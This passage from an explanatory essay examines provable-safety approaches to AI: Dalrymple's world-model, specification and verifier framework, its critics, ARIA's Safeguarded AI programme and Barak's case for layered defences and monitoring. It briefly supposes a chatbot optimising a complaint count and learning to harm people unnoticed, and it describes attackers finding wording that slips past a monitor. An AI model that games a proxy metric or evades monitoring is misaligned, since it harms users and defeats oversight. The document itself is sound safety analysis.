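Cryptographers disagree about how useful such proofs are. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to their field. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called their claims "utterly wrong". *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* also gives an extreme case of trying to prove the wrong statement. A researcher planned to verify a formula about his operating system until a colleague showed that the formula was true of every function, so proving it would have revealed nothing specific to the system.

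The commenter's claim about alignment is harder to accept. Nobody has reduced the safety of a training method to a single well-studied problem, and the best outcome Christiano expected was the kind of evidence that supports a cipher. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard people have tried to break the cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green has begun a survey of how many hours people have spent attacking the problems behind public-key encryption, which he announced in *New website*. Alignment proposals have received far less of this scrutiny. Christiano wrote in 2021 that very few people were taking his approach.

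### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues want more than a record of failed attacks. A "guaranteed safe" AI system, as they define it, comes with a quantitative guarantee made from three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a reliable bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

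The guarantee need not depend on understanding the AI. Suppose a neural network steers a machine, and the machine's distance x from the correct position shrinks by at least 10 percent at every step. Then x² shrinks by at least 19 percent, so a machine that starts within one metre of the correct position will stay within one metre of it. A quantity that must keep falling, like x², is called a Lyapunov function. An AI can search for one, and a small program can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

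One of their simpler examples is a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order, that provably can't make certain pathogens. The specification might say:

*For every order, if any stretch of 50 letters matches a sequence on the forbidden list, make nothing.*

The world model needs to cover only the machine's program and hardware. DNA has four letters, so there are 4^50, or about 10^30, possible sequences of 50 letters. As with the no-crash proofs, a proof about the program could cover all of them. The specification has gaps, since a customer could order shorter pieces and join them together, but everyone can agree on whether the machine has violated it.

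A chatbot that never gives harmful advice is much harder to specify. Imagine that someone asks whether it is safe to fast for two days. Fasting may be harmless for a healthy adult and deadly for a diabetic who takes insulin. One possible specification is

P(harm if the chatbot answers) − P(harm if it says nothing) ≤ 1 in a million.

To guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, its developers would need a world model that predicts who is asking, whether they will follow the advice and how their bodies will respond. They would also have to define harm, which people dispute in borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but the developers would then have to extract its beliefs reliably from the network. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, might track harm well until a capable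 AI starts to optimise it. The chatbot could then learn to give advice that hurts people without making them complain.

A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian, but engineers can define a collision, so they can state what a self-driving car must avoid. This works because a collision is a physical event, but most of the harm a chatbot can do cannot be described so simply.

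### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof needs a complete set of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to one. Dickson adds that even with the rules, it would be very hard to collect enough data about the starting conditions to derive a strong guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a more ambitious version of the DNA synthesiser, which would reject any sequence someone could use to make a pathogen or toxin. It would have to predict what an unfamiliar molecule does in a living body. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

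Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated such objections. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that it can represent people by the whole range of things they might do without predicting which they will choose. They add that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and their method at least requires writing them down for others to challenge. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible.

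The last reply is the least convincing. An attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, whereas the verifier has to account for everything the AI might do. People might also be unable to inspect the AI's own world model, as in Christiano's third example.

Including uncertainty is sensible, but it weakens the guarantee. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system with a perfect proof stays safe for n steps with probability at least

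(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is one in a million, the chance of no failure is 99.9 percent over 1,000 steps but only 37 percent over a million. Matching a cipher's 2^-128 chance of failure over a million steps would require an ε of about 2^-148. No science of human behaviour or biology comes near that. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running the system for a short period and then checking it again, which would help provided that people notice errors in the model before those errors do damage.

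Other defenders of formal methods reply that the difficulty of past verification doesn't predict how hard future verification will be, because AI is making proofs much easier to produce. That is true of proofs about software, but Dickson's main objection is about the world model.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British government programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has tried to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple directed the programme, which set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would check what other AI systems do and provide safety guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

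The programme's aims are now narrower. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, gives two reasons. General-purpose AI improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building verification tools. It also came to seem less likely that countries would agree in time to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, now wants to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple remains as technical adviser. The programme ends in late 2027.

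ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) says the agency cancelled a planned round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects will finish. In a call for proposals that closed in July, the agency sought two kinds of team, one to build and verify security-critical components and the other to attack them.

ARIA has started with software, where specifications are easiest to write and a proof needs the smallest world model. It did not say that Dickson was right, and it still hopes to extend the tools to energy grids and medical supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds also supports verified software, but warns that it is no substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. Verification can let a server withstand a hostile AI's attempts to break in, but it does not make the AI less hostile.

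### Barak's case for more nines

In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, doubts that alignment will have an equivalent of AES. Although he has worked on cryptography, he expects AI safety to resemble computer security as a whole. In his view, no single idea will solve it, and developers will need many imperfect layers of defence, some of which they have to install years in advance.

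Barak wants AI systems to follow detailed specifications, and to interpret unclear cases as a reasonable person would, instead of working out for themselves what is best for humanity. For high-stakes uses, he thinks developers should be able to reach as many "nines" of reliability as they need by spending more on safety, but he acknowledges that nobody knows how to do this for AI.

His comparison with aviation suggests how far away it may be. Commercial airlines have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, or roughly 2^-24. Over 50 years, the death rate per kilometre fell about a hundredfold, or one bit every seven and a half years, whereas a cipher's designer can gain a bit just by lengthening the key.

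Barak also considers detection more important than prevention. Someone who wants dangerous help from a chatbot has to get past its refusals only once, but has to escape notice on every attempt. If a monitor has an independent 10 percent chance of flagging each request, the chance of making 50 requests unnoticed is

0.9^50 ≈ 0.5 percent.

A monitor can also flag doubtful requests without refusing them, so honest users lose less. But the chances of detecting each attempt are not really independent, since an attacker who finds wording that the monitor misses can use it every time. Detection also requires someone to investigate the alarms and act before the harm is done. Barak warns that so much monitoring could help governments spy on their citizens.

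This approach depends on people being able to recover from some failures. Barak argues that humanity could survive even an unaligned superintelligence, in which case developers can learn from accidents, as airlines did, and a method that fails occasionally may be good enough. Yudkowsky thinks people should never put themselves in the position of having to outwit one. If he is right, people might not recover from the first serious failure, so a low average failure rate would offer little reassurance.
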